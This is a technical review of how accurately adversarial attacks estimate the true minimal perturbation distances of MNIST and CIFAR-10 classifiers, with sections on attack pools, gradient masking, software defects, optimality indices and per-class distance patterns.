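Marro and Lombardi drew about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nearly equal numbers from each class. For each data set they built three architectures, A, B and C, and trained each in three ways: standard training, adversarial training, and what they call ReLU training. ReLU training combines adversarial training with pruning and a loss term that discourages ReLU units from switching between on and off, which makes the solver's problem easier. All six architectures are convolutional except MNIST A, which has a single fully connected hidden layer.

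The attack pool contained the Brendel–Bethge attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepFool, PGD, the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (a close relative of PGD that repeats the fast gradient step) and uniform noise. Marro and Lombardi searched over budgets for the attacks that need one, and kept the smallest L-infinity distance that any of the seven found for each image.

They ran the pool with two groups of settings. The "strong" settings allowed up to 5,000 iterations for most attacks on CIFAR-10 and took about three months to tune by hand on separate images. The "balanced" settings mostly allowed 100 or 200 iterations, and the whole run took about eight hours on one desktop computer.

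MIPVerify, the mixed-integer solver by Tjeng and colleagues, computed the exact distances. It used the attacks' results as upper bounds to speed up the proof and ran for up to two hours on each difficult image. The experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi published all the adversarial examples from the solver and the attacks as a data set called UG100. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the true ones.

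### The size of the overestimates

With the strong settings, the pool's mean distance exceeded the true mean by an average of 4.09% across the nine MNIST networks and 2.21% across the nine CIFAR-10 networks. The last three columns of the table give the overestimate for each network. The accuracy shown is for standard training.

| Architecture | Hidden layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Standard | Adversarial | ReLU |
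|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 100 fully connected units | 79,510 | 95.9% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| MNIST B | One convolutional, 4 filters | 2,674 | 89.6% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| MNIST C | One convolutional, 8 filters | 3,098 | 90.7% | 4.5% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 A | One convolutional, 8 filters | 18,234 | 54.0% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 B | One convolutional, 20 filters | 11,330 | 55.8% | 1.4% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
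| CIFAR-10 C | Two convolutional, 8 filters each | 1,922 | 47.9% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

The fully connected network lowers the MNIST average. Without it, the mean overestimate for MNIST is 5.1%.

In every architecture, the pool overestimated distances more after adversarial training than after standard training. Comparisons based on attacks therefore make adversarial training look slightly better than it is, usually by one to three percentage points, though for MNIST C the gap is about four. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022), a thesis with the same result tables, suggests that adversarial training may make it harder to judge a network's robustness from attacks.

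Marro and Lombardi also found that the pool's distance was less than 1/255 (one step in pixel value in an image file) above the true one for 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 figure is less impressive than it seems, because the distances are so short. In the plots for the networks with standard training, the true distances reach only about 0.03. For an image at a distance of 0.010, an error of 1/255 is an overestimate of 39%. Even the fast gradient sign method, which overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by 32% on average, was within 1/255 for 69% of the images.

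No attack found an adversarial example at a smaller distance than the solver did. Such an example would have shown that the solver's proof was wrong, so this is some evidence that the solver worked correctly here.

### Single attacks and smaller pools

The attacks did much worse alone than together. The next table gives each attack's average overestimate with the strong settings, and the R-squared of a straight line that predicts the true distances from the attack's distances. R-squared is 1 if the line predicts every true distance exactly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.

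| Attack | MNIST | R-squared | CIFAR-10 | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 11% | 0.966 | 20% | 0.934 |
| PGD | 11% | 0.975 | 19% | 0.952 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 0.910 | 11% | 0.926 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 22% | 0.923 | 6% | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient sign | 44% | 0.761 | 32% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
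| Whole pool | 4% | 0.992 | 2% | 0.997 |

The ranking of attacks depends on the data set. DeepFool was the best single attack on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST four others beat it. (The figure for the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10 leaves out the 8% of images where it found no adversarial example.)

The Brendel–Bethge result on CIFAR-10 is probably due to a step size limit that was too small. The strong settings limited steps to 0.00001 and reduced that limit by a quarter every 50 steps. If the limit applies to the L-infinity length of each step, the attack could move at most 0.002 in total, too little to get from a distant starting image to the nearest boundary point. The balanced settings allowed steps 100 times as long, and the overestimate fell from 509% to 51%. This may also be why the balanced pool did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than the strong one, at 2.04%, despite using far fewer iterations.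 On MNIST it did slightly worse, at 4.65%.

An attack with a poor average can still improve a pool of attacks. On MNIST, removing the Brendel–Bethge attack raised the pool's overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack, although three of the others had better averages on their own. Its estimate was within 1/255 of the true distance for 59% of the images, more often than any other attack's, but its errors on the remaining images were large. A pool keeps the smallest distance found for each image, so the other attacks can make up for those errors.

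The mix of attacks therefore matters more than their number. For each pool size, Marro and Lombardi looked for the combination of attacks with the highest R-squared. On MNIST, PGD alone overestimated the true distance by 11.0%, PGD with Carlini–Wagner by 8.0%, and those two with Brendel–Bethge by 4.7%. Adding four more attacks reduced the overestimate only to 4.1%. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool, PGD and Carlini–Wagner together overestimated it by 2.5%, close to the full pool's 2.2%. The fast gradient sign method and uniform noise added almost nothing on either data set.

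These figures are also consistent with the 2017 test, in which a single attack on a small digit-classification network had an average error of about 12%. The later experiment's errors are much smaller mainly because it combined attacks, since single attacks were no more accurate on its networks.

### Correcting an overestimate

Marro and Lombardi point out that an attack that always overestimated the true distance by exactly 10% would be as useful as an exact solver for many purposes, because one could divide its estimates by 1.1. The accuracy of such a correction depends on how predictable the overestimate is, so they report R-squared. To apply a linear correction, one fits a straight line that predicts the true distance from the pool's distance on images whose true distances are known, then uses that line for other images.

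The following example uses invented distances for five images.

| Image | Pool distance | True distance | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 |
| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0195 | 0.0194 |
| 3 | 0.0300 | 0.0285 | 0.0290 |
| 4 | 0.0400 | 0.0390 | 0.0386 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.0482 | 0.0483 |

The least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, is

corrected distance = 0.00011 + 0.963 × pool distance.

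For a new image with a pool distance of 0.0250, the correction gives 0.0242. It removes the average error of 3.4%, but a corrected distance is no longer an upper bound. For images 1, 2 and 4, the corrected distance is slightly below the true distance.

Marro notes that a few unusually large overestimates can make a least-squares line too low for other images. Quantile regression is less sensitive to them. It fits a line so that a chosen share of the true distances lies below it. With a share of 50%, the line estimates a typical true distance. With 1%, it gives a cautious estimate, which is below the true distance for about 99% of images.

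Marro and Lombardi tested this by fitting the lines on four fifths of the images and checking them on the remaining fifth, repeated five times. With the strong pool, the 1% line was very accurate, with between 0.9% and 1.2% of the true distances below it in all 18 networks. The 99% line was less reliable, and in one network only 90% of the true distances were below it. This may be because the pool often finds the exact distance, so many images lie almost on the line where the two distances are equal, and a tiny shift in the fitted line puts many of them on the wrong side. With the balanced pool, the 1% line also failed in one network, where about 4% of the true distances were below it.

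The 1% line gives an approximate lower bound for most images, but it requires running some attacks. It doesn't prove a bound for any single image, and it holds only for images similar to those used in the fit.

The correction also has to be fitted to each network. For MNIST C with adversarial training, the right factor is 1.088 on average. Dividing the distances of MNIST A with standard training by this factor would make them 6.7% too short on average, a larger error than the original 1.5%. This limits the method in practice, because fitting the line requires true distances for the network being measured. If a solver can provide these for a few hundred images, the correction saves work on the rest, but it can't be used on networks where the solver can't provide any.

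### Why a high R-squared does not settle the order of classes

R-squared measures how well a line predicts the distances of single images. These distances vary a great deal, so even an R-squared of 0.997 can leave errors larger than the difference between two classes' average distances. After the correction, the standard deviation of the remaining errors is √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true distances. That is 5.5% of the true distances' standard deviation for CIFAR-10, where R² averages 0.997, and 9% for MNIST, where it averages 0.992.

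Errors unrelated to class would mostly cancel out in an average over 200 images, but an error that all the images of a class share can change how the classes rank. For example, suppose the true average distance is 0.0200 for cats and 0.0203 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.010 within each class. If the attacks overestimate every cat's distance by 4% and every dog's by 1%, the measured averages are 0.0208 and 0.0205, which reverses the order. R-squared for the two classes together is still about 0.999, because the spread within each class is much larger than the errors. The linear correction doesn't fix this, because it applies the same line to both classes.

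R-squared can be high even when the estimates are far from the true distances. Uniform noise overestimated CIFAR-10 distances by a factor of 13, yet its R-squared was 0.910. R-squared also rises when the true distances vary more between images. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, R-squared is 0.99 when the standard deviation of the true distances is 0.010, and 0.89 when it is 0.003.

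Marro and Lombardi give overestimates by network and by attack, but not by class. The published data could fill this gap, because UG100 has between 219 and 228 images from every class. One could calculate the average true distance and the average pool distance for each class and check whether both rank the classes in the same order.

### Images that the solver did not finish

Attacks can be compared with exact distances only on the images that the solver finished, and these may be easier than the rest. In the 2017 test, the attack's distances were longer on average for the unfinished cases. The published averages imply that its mean L-infinity distance on the standard network was 0.042 for finished cases and 0.078 for unfinished ones. For the adversarially trained network, they imply means of 0.21 and 0.29 in L-infinity, and 6.4 and 12.5 in L1.

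Marro and Lombardi report excluding an average of 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR-10 images because MIPVerify had not proved their distances optimal. For CIFAR-10 B with standard training, the excluded share would be 44%. The earlier thesis gives much lower averages, 4.38% and 1.56% respectively, for what appear to be the same results.

The reported percentages fit the thesis's counts better than the paper's. For MNIST C with adversarial training, both documents report that 48.78% of the images had an error below 1/255. The thesis's count leaves 2,001 images for this network, and 976 of 2,001 is 48.78%. The paper's count leaves 2,180, and no whole number of images out of 2,180 gives that percentage. The percentages for the other eight MNIST networks also fit the thesis's counts. So the exclusions were probably smaller than the paper states, although only the researchers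 could confirm this.

If the attacks overestimated the distances of the missing images by 30%, and the true distances were similar to those of the other images, the average overestimate would rise to about 7% for both data sets at the paper's exclusion rates. At the thesis's rates, it would be 5.2% for MNIST and 2.6% for CIFAR-10. The effect would be larger if the missing distances were longer than average, because they would count for more in the mean distance.

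However, an image that is hard for a solver may not be hard for an attack. Solvers have trouble when many ReLU units are undecided, whereas attacks fail because of local minima or uninformative gradients. For the CIFAR-10 C architecture, both documents report that MIPVerify solved every image after ReLU training and at least 99% after standard training. The overestimates were 2.4% and 2.1%, close to the CIFAR-10 average, so at least for these two networks, leaving out hard images doesn't explain the low figures.

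### From small networks to large ones

The networks in this experiment are very small, with 100 to 1,800 ReLU units, and only CIFAR-10 C has more than one hidden layer. Solvers at the time could sometimes handle much larger networks. *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey, put the limit at about 10,000 neurons and six layers for networks without special training. But Marro and Lombardi needed the exact minimum for thousands of images, which is harder than checking a single radius, and they spent about four months looking for networks that were both reasonably accurate and solvable.

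Errors may well be larger in deep CNNs, because more layers can divide the input space into many more linear regions, which gives a search more opportunities to end in a local minimum. The CIFAR-10 results don't show whether this happens. With standard training, the overestimate was 1.6% for the network with 1,800 ReLU units, 1.4% for the one with 980 and 2.1% for the one with 464. The last has two convolutional layers, but one network is not enough to show a trend with depth.

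The CIFAR-10 networks were also inaccurate. They classified 48% to 56% of the test images correctly with standard training, and only 32% to 37% after ReLU training. Marro and Lombardi measured the distance to any change in the label the network assigns, so their CIFAR-10 comparison includes misclassified images, which make up about half of it or more. The boundaries around these images may differ from those around correctly classified images, which most studies of adversarial distance use.

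The figures also apply only to L-infinity. Attacks use different steps and constraints for L1 and L2, so an overestimate of 2% in one norm doesn't imply the same in another. None of the 18 networks included a defence that deliberately hides its gradients, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a whole pool of attacks can fail when gradients are uninformative.

Newer solvers could extend the comparison to much larger networks. α,β-CROWN could probably find the true distances of many images in the six CNN-7 networks mentioned earlier, and researchers could compare these distances with the results of an attack pool. But attacks might behave differently on these networks, which had certified training, than on ordinary CNNs.

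## How can estimates be checked in networks too large to solve?

For most CNNs, no solver can compute the true distances, so researchers have to check an attack's estimates against other estimates. If an attack returns an altered image at distance 1.8 with a new label, 1.8 is a valid upper bound whether the true distance is 1.7 or 0.6, so the result alone doesn't show how accurate the estimate is. Several problems can increase the estimate without being detectable from the result: uninformative gradients, too few steps, steps that are too large, a poor starting point, and software that continues after the label has changed.

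### Masked gradients

Gradient masking, which can make CLEVER scores far too high, also makes attacks unreliable. In its simplest form, the gradient becomes too small for the computer to represent. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy. With two classes, the length of this gradient is the length of the logit gap's gradient times the probability of the wrong class, which is about e⁻ᵍ for a large gap g. A gap of 5 gives a factor of 0.007, which is harmless because PGD rescales its steps. A gap of 110 gives a factor of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores zero and PGD does not move, however close the boundary is.

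In 2020, Pang and co-workers published a defence that trains networks with a new loss function. For a 110-layer residual CNN on CIFAR-10, they reported a robust accuracy of 31.4% under L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. They knew that PGD with cross-entropy was a weak attack on this network, so they used their own loss in the attack. Croce and Hein attacked the network with FAB, and the robust accuracy fell to 0.3%.

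This is the network with very large logits on which PGD with cross-entropy had failed. PGD gave the same result, 90.2%, with steps five times as large, so anyone who varied only the step size would have thought the result was stable. But once Croce and Hein had rescaled the logits, the larger steps lowered the figure from 12.9% to 2.5%.

Masking distorts distances in the same way. The table shows the average L2 distances that Croce and Hein found with three attacks on three networks for handwritten digits.

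| Training | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.24 |

The three attacks give nearly the same average L2 distance on the standard network. But DeepFool's average is more than four times FAB's on the network with L-infinity training, a CNN with two convolutional layers. This network has the largest distances of the three when measured with DeepFool, but with FAB its distances are only 12% larger than the standard network's and half those of the network with L2 training. Each average covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the averages may not be over exactly the same images, but this could hardly explain a factor of four.

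Croce and Hein attribute the gap to masking, citing Tramèr and Boneh's argument that L-infinity training on digits gives a false impression of robustness in L1 and L2. FAB's average of 1.12 is also an upper bound, so the true average may be lower.

### Step size and toolbox software

An attack that moves in equal steps and stops at the first label change can return only certain distances. Siedel and colleagues ran their early-stopped version of PGD with several step sizes on 50 CIFAR-10 images, using the wide residual network with standard training. With large steps, the L-infinity distances clustered at a few separate values.

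Siedel and colleagues found a mean L-infinity distance of 0.0052 for their network. Steps of 1/255 would normally allow only the values 0.0039, 0.0078, 0.0118 and so on, so an image whose label changes at 0.0040 would get an estimate of 0.0078, almost twice the right value. The typical overshoot is half a step, which is 38% of the mean distance for steps of 1/255 but only 3% for the steps of 0.0003 that they chose. Smaller steps take longer. Larger steps could give the same precision by bisecting the last step after the label has changed, which would take a few extra forward passes.

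An early-stopped attack finds no adversarial example if its step limit is too low. Siedel and colleagues allowed 500 steps on two of their networks and 10,000 on the one with adversarial training, but both of their attacks still failed on 4% of that network's images. They assigned these images the largest distance found for any other image. These values are placeholders, not upper bounds, because neither attack found an altered image with a new label. It is harder to notice when a minimum-norm attack runs out of steps, because it usually still returns an adversarial example, but one that is too far from the original image.

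Siedel and colleagues also compared attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a popular software library, on 20 images. Their results for the standard network differed by norm:

- In L-infinity, DeepFool, a related attack called NewtonFool and the elastic-net attack gave erratic and often large distances. So did ART's iterative fast gradient sign method, which has its own early stopping. The Carlini–Wagner attack did well, and so did HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the network's output and no gradients.
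- In L2, the Carlini–Wagner attack tended to find the shortest perturbations, but it took about 40 times as long as early-stopped PGD, which still did better on some images.
- In L1, the elastic-net attack beat early-stopped PGD on almost every image.

The comparison covers only twenty images and one library. DeepFool's poor result is still notable, because it was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 in Marro and Lombardi's exact comparison, which also used L-infinity. The difference in networks could explain this, but ART's version of the algorithm or its settings are just as likely to be the cause.

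ART's own versions of PGD never stopped when the label changed, so Siedel and colleagues left them out. Such a program uses its whole perturbation budget, so with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 it would typically return a distance of about 0.031 for every image, six times the network's mean. That distance would be a valid upper bound, but it would be determined by the budget rather than the image.

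### Comparing an attack with the best of a pool

Without true distances, one can still measure how far an attack falls short of other attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks. They allowed at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes. For each image, they kept the smallest distance that any attack found. These best distances give a robustness curve for the whole pool, and the optimality index compares an attack's curve with it:

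index = (a · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a · ε₀ − area under the pool's curve)

Here a is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the largest of the best distances, where the pool's curve reaches zero. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. The index is 1 if the attack matches the pool everywhere in that range and 0 if it finds nothing closer than ε₀.

The index is easy to calculate by hand when the network classifies every unaltered image correctly. The numerator is then the average of ε₀ − d over all images, where d is the smaller of ε₀ and the attack's distance. The following example uses invented distances.

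| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The largest best distance is 0.40, so ε₀ = 0.40. For the pool, the differences are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.15. For attack A, they are 0.30, 0.16, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.14, so its index is 0.14/0.15, or 93%. Attack B's average is 0.1275 and its index is 85%.

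But attack B has the shorter mean distance, 0.273 compared with 0.285 for attack A. Attack A's largest error is on image 4, where its distance exceeds ε₀, and the index excludes everything beyond ε₀.

An index of 93% also doesn't mean that the distances are 7% too long, because the missing 7% is a share of ε₀ minus the mean best distance. Suppose a fifth image has a distance of 2.00 and both attacks find it. Attack A's errors stay the same, but ε₀ becomes 2.00 and the attack's index rises to 98%. If ε₀ is five times the mean best distance, an attack with an index of 99% finds distances that are on average at least 4% longer than the pool's.

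### The same attack in different software

On CIFAR-10, the highest average index was 93.2% in L1, 92.9% in L2 and 97.6% in L-infinity, each from a different attack. No attack reached 100%, so in every norm the pool as a whole found shorter perturbations than the best single attack did. Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, so its size does not determine how far they move, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

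A low index may reflect the software more than the algorithm. In L1, the original code of Auto-PGD had an index of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version had about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to an ART default that starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the queries before the search has tried smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet in L2, Auto-PGD had an index of 95.9% in one library but 36.2% in its original code. Here the original code used cross-entropy loss, while the library used a different loss function.

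The Brendel–Bethge attack from the Foolbox library had an L2 index of only 31% and found adversarial examples for just 38% of the images, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, an attack should always succeed, because it may turn the image into any other picture, including one with a different label. The 38% success rate alone therefore shows that something failed. The original program crashes if even one image in a batch lacks a starting picture with another label. The algorithm itself is probably not to blame, since it came close to the best results in the comparison by Pintor and colleagues.

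Many programs also return the last altered image they tried, even if an earlier one was closer. Cinà and colleagues avoided this by recording every query and keeping the closest adversarial example from the whole run. Without such a record, the same program may give longer distances than those in the benchmark.

Cinà and colleagues also had to shorten the Carlini–Wagner attack's long search to fit the limit of 2,000 queries, so the attack's index reflects only a short run.

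### Dividing the queries among several attacks

Since no single attack matches the pool, Scionis and colleagues looked for a small group of attacks that comes close to it. They used their program for dividing queries, which aims for a high average index. They then tested the resulting division on 13 defended networks that were not used to choose it, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The average index on these networks was within 0.4 percentage points of the average on the 17 networks used to choose the division, so the division was not merely tailored to those 17.

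They compared these groups of attacks with AutoAttack, the standard test for published defences. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: two versions of Auto-PGD, FAB, and Square, which uses no gradients. The table gives the number of held-out networks on which the new groups matched or beat AutoAttack's index.

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
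| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

In L2, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries on these networks to test a single perturbation budget. With 4,000 queries, the new groups found a distance for every image, which gives the whole curve.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AutoAttack, which doesn't return distances. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. But the L2 result doesn't depend on the lines. At the usual single budget, the new groups left robust accuracy as low as or lower than AutoAttack did on all 13 networks, even with 4,000 queries. In L-infinity, AutoAttack did better on the single-budget test, and the new groups matched or beat it on only five networks with 12,000 queries.

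These results cover more than CNNs. Scionis and colleagues identify two of the CIFAR-10 defences as ResNet-18 networks, which are CNNs, and one of these is in the held-out group. But their ImageNet defences include one by Debenedetti and co-workers, who train vision transformers, which relate patches of a picture to one another instead of relying on convolutional filters. Cinà and colleagues also used a model from Debenedetti's team, but their two undefended networks, a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, are CNNs.

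"Budget" can mean the permitted size of the perturbation or the number of queries, and changing the size affected the rankings much more. When it changed, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in L-infinity. Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by the area under the whole curve, and this order hardly changed when they raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000. It was identical in six of the eight combinations of data set and norm, and the other two had only a tie and a few small swaps. This is good evidence that 4,000 queries are enough to rank these defences with this pool of attacks, though a different pool might give another order.

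### When every attack misses the same point

A group of attacks can have an index of 100% and still overestimate the distances. In the example with four images, attacks A and B together have an index of 100% because the index compares them with themselves. If the true distance of image 3 were 0.15, in a region that neither attack reached, the true mean would be 0.2125. The mean of A and B's pooled distances is 0.25, so their estimates would be 18% too long on average. Adding a third attack that finds the point at 0.15 would lower attack A's index from 93% to 75%, though A's own distances would stay the same.

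The pool of seven attacks that Marro and Lombardi used on small networks would also have an index of 100% by definition, yet on one network its mean distance was 8.8% above the true mean. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for large CNNs.

Attacks in a pool are likely to make the same errors, because most start at or near the original image and follow gradients of the same logits. If following those gradients leads to the farther of two regions, a hundred attacks may all end there. The number of attacks in a pool is therefore a poor guide to its quality, especially if many are versions of the same algorithm. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks and cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

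The same problem weakens their shortcut for comparing two networks. They test one network with the full 12,000 queries and a new one with only 4,000. If the new network's curve already lies below the other everywhere, they conclude that the new network is less robust and that further queries cannot reverse the outcome. More queries can only lower the new curve, but the first network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it too. The conclusion is therefore safe only for this pool with this number of queries. In their example, the curves are far apart and one network's area is almost twice the other's, so a reversal would require a very large hidden error.

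### What more steps, restarts and other attacks can reveal

A convergence check repeats the measurement with more effort and looks for shorter distances. If it finds one, the earlier estimate was too large by at least the difference. If it finds none, the estimate may be right, or both runs may have failed in the same way.

Running an attack for more steps shows whether the search had stopped too early. On the held-out networks of Scionis and colleagues, tripling the total number of queries raised the average index from 97.8% to 98.9% in L1 but only from 99.3% to 99.6% in L-infinity, so 4,000 queries had left more room for improvement in L1. Part of this gain came from restarts and from runs aimed at other classes. If a single run has settled at a local minimum, extra steps only give a more precise value for the same wrong distance. Smaller steps and bisection locate more accurately where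 the attack's route crosses the boundary, but they do not show whether another route would have been shorter.

Restarting an attack from random points shows whether the result depends on where the search began. Croce and Hein ran PGD and FAB with 1, 10 and 100 starts on two CNNs with L-infinity adversarial training. The table gives the robust accuracy measured with each attack.

| Network and budget | Attack | 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts |
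|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, L2 of 2 | PGD | 77.8% | 67.0% | 57.8% |
| Digits, L2 of 2 | FAB | 15.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Digits, L-infinity of 0.325 | PGD | 74.9% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| Digits, L-infinity of 0.325 | FAB | 86.2% | 83.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 of 20 | PGD | 32.9% | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 of 20 | FAB | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

On the digit network in L2, FAB's measured distance was above 2 for 15.6% of the images with one start and for almost none with 100, which clearly showed that one start was not enough. On the CIFAR-10 network, PGD's result changed by only 0.1 percentage points between 1 and 100 starts, which wrongly suggested that it was reliable. FAB broke nearly all the images that PGD had failed to break, and the elastic-net attack reduced the share left unbroken to 0.9%.

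Trying a different kind of attack can therefore reveal errors that restarts miss. Either attack can be the stronger one. In L-infinity on the digit network, 100 starts of FAB left 81.3%, while a single start of PGD left 74.9%. Neither attack alone would have been a safe choice for both networks.

The second attack is most useful if it doesn't depend on the same gradients. HopSkipJump uses only the network's output, so it can still work when gradients vanish. In the L-infinity test by Siedel and colleagues, it found shorter perturbations than early-stopped PGD for some of the 20 images, although PGD did better on average and needed less time per step. But an attack without gradients can also settle at a point that is only locally closest, so even close agreement between HopSkipJump and PGD wouldn't prove that the distance is right. A lower bound from a verifier would confirm the estimate if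 it were close to the attack's distance, but such bounds are rarely available or tight for large CNNs.

Faulty software is easier to catch, because it can be tested on models whose true distances are known. For a linear classifier with two classes, the formula gives the exact distance, and the search has no local minimum to get stuck in. If an attack returns a much longer distance there, its steps are too coarse, its settings are unsuitable or it has a bug. A version of PGD that ignores the label change would fail this test. For small CNNs, the UG100 data set provides true L-infinity distances. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee good results on a deep network.

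## What patterns between classes have been reported?

Within one network, images of some classes seem to lie closer to the decision boundary than images of others, and attacks make the network confuse some pairs of classes much more often than other pairs. Most of the evidence comes from counting successful attacks, and only a few researchers have measured distances for each class.

### Digits that are hard to leave or hard to reach

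Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, made two source-target matrices for a LeNet-type CNN that classifies MNIST digits. Their attack brightens two pixels at a time, in three steps:

1. Compute the gradients of all ten logits at the current image.
2. For each pair of pixels, add up the two slopes of the target's logit and, separately, the slopes of all the other logits.
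3. Among the pairs with a positive first sum and a negative second sum, choose the one with the largest product (ignoring the sign) and set both pixels to full brightness.

The attack repeats these steps until the network outputs the target or 14.5% of the pixels have changed. The size of a change is the share of altered pixels, so the results aren't comparable with L1, L2 or L-infinity distances.

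Papernot and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify each of 10,000 test images of digits as each of the nine other digits. About 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed 4% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Average distortion followed a similar pattern, with the highest distortions and the lowest success rates both occurring when the target was 1.

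The attack may have caused part of this pattern. It can only add ink, so it can make a 1 look like an 8 by adding strokes, but it can't remove strokes to make an 8 look like a 1. This would explain why 1 and 7, which have few strokes, were easy to turn into other digits and hard to produce from them. Papernot and colleagues also tried an attack that only removes ink, by darkening pixels, and it succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. A source-target matrix for that attack would show whether the pattern reverses.

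### "Hardness" and an "adversarial distance" that is not a norm

The distortion matrix covers only successful attempts. If half the images in a pair fail, the average leaves out the hardest ones and makes the pair look easier than it is. Papernot and colleagues therefore combined both matrices in a measure they call hardness. They ran the attack with nine limits on the share of altered pixels, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and recorded the success rate τ and the average distortion ε of the successes for each limit. The hardness of source s and target t is the area under the curve of ε against τ:

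H(s, t) ≈ sum over k of (τₖ₊₁ − τₖ) · (εₖ₊₁ + εₖ) / 2

As an invented example, suppose that four images need changes to 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of their pixels.

| Limit | Success rate | Average distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 3% |
| 6% | 75% | 4% |
| 8% | 100% | 5% |

The hardness is 0.25 × (2.5 + 3.5 + 4.5), or about 2.6%. This is lower than the average change the images need, 5%, because each row includes the easy images again. If the attack never succeeded on the fourth image, the last row would repeat the third and the hardness would fall to 1.5%, even though the pair would be harder. The measure is therefore useful for comparing pairs only if the attack eventually succeeds on nearly all their images. This was probably true for most pairs, given the overall success rate of 97%.

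Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict hardness without running the attack. Their predictor, which they call "adversarial distance", is one minus the share of pixels that would help the attack at the original image. A pixel helps if brightening it raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the other logits. If 196 of 784 pixels help, the value is 0.75. Despite its name, the predictor isn't the norm of any perturbation. For the published matrix, they counted pairs of pixels instead. They averaged the predictor over 1,000 images and judged that it agreed well with the hardness matrix.

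This predictor is very different from a distance to the boundary. In a linear classifier, for example, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the predictor gives every image the same value for a given target, even if one image is ten times as far from the boundary as another.

### One image to represent each class

Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, measured L2 distances between digits with the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. They attacked 100 images of each digit on a LeNet-type network and averaged the distances for each of the 90 pairs, which took 9,000 runs. To compare many networks with different designs and training settings, they chose one "best estimate" image for each digit, the one whose distances were closest to the averages. This reduced the work to 90 runs for each further network.

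Their evidence for the shortcut is weak. They compared the source-target map for the ten chosen images with the map of the averages and called the two comparable, but gave no correlation or average error. They had also chosen the images for being close to those averages, so some agreement was inevitable. A fair test would choose the images on one network and compare their distances with 100-image averages on another, where the same images might be unusually close to or far from a boundary.

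Burkard and Lagesse trained the standard network 100 times, and the mean distance over all pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.03. Every repetition used the same ten images, so this shows that the results are repeatable for those images, but not that the images represent their classes.

The shortcut is still plausible for detecting large changes in the overall mean. Moving the network's filters two pixels at a time instead of one reduced the mean from 2.28 to 1.60, and randomly blanking half the input pixels during training raised it to 2.63. The shortcut is much less suitable for comparing pairs of digits, because each entry in the matrix depends on a single image. Distances on the standard network ranged from 1.21 to 3.84, so some pairs are probably closer than others, but a small difference between two pairs is weak evidence that one is closer.

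### Robust accuracy by class

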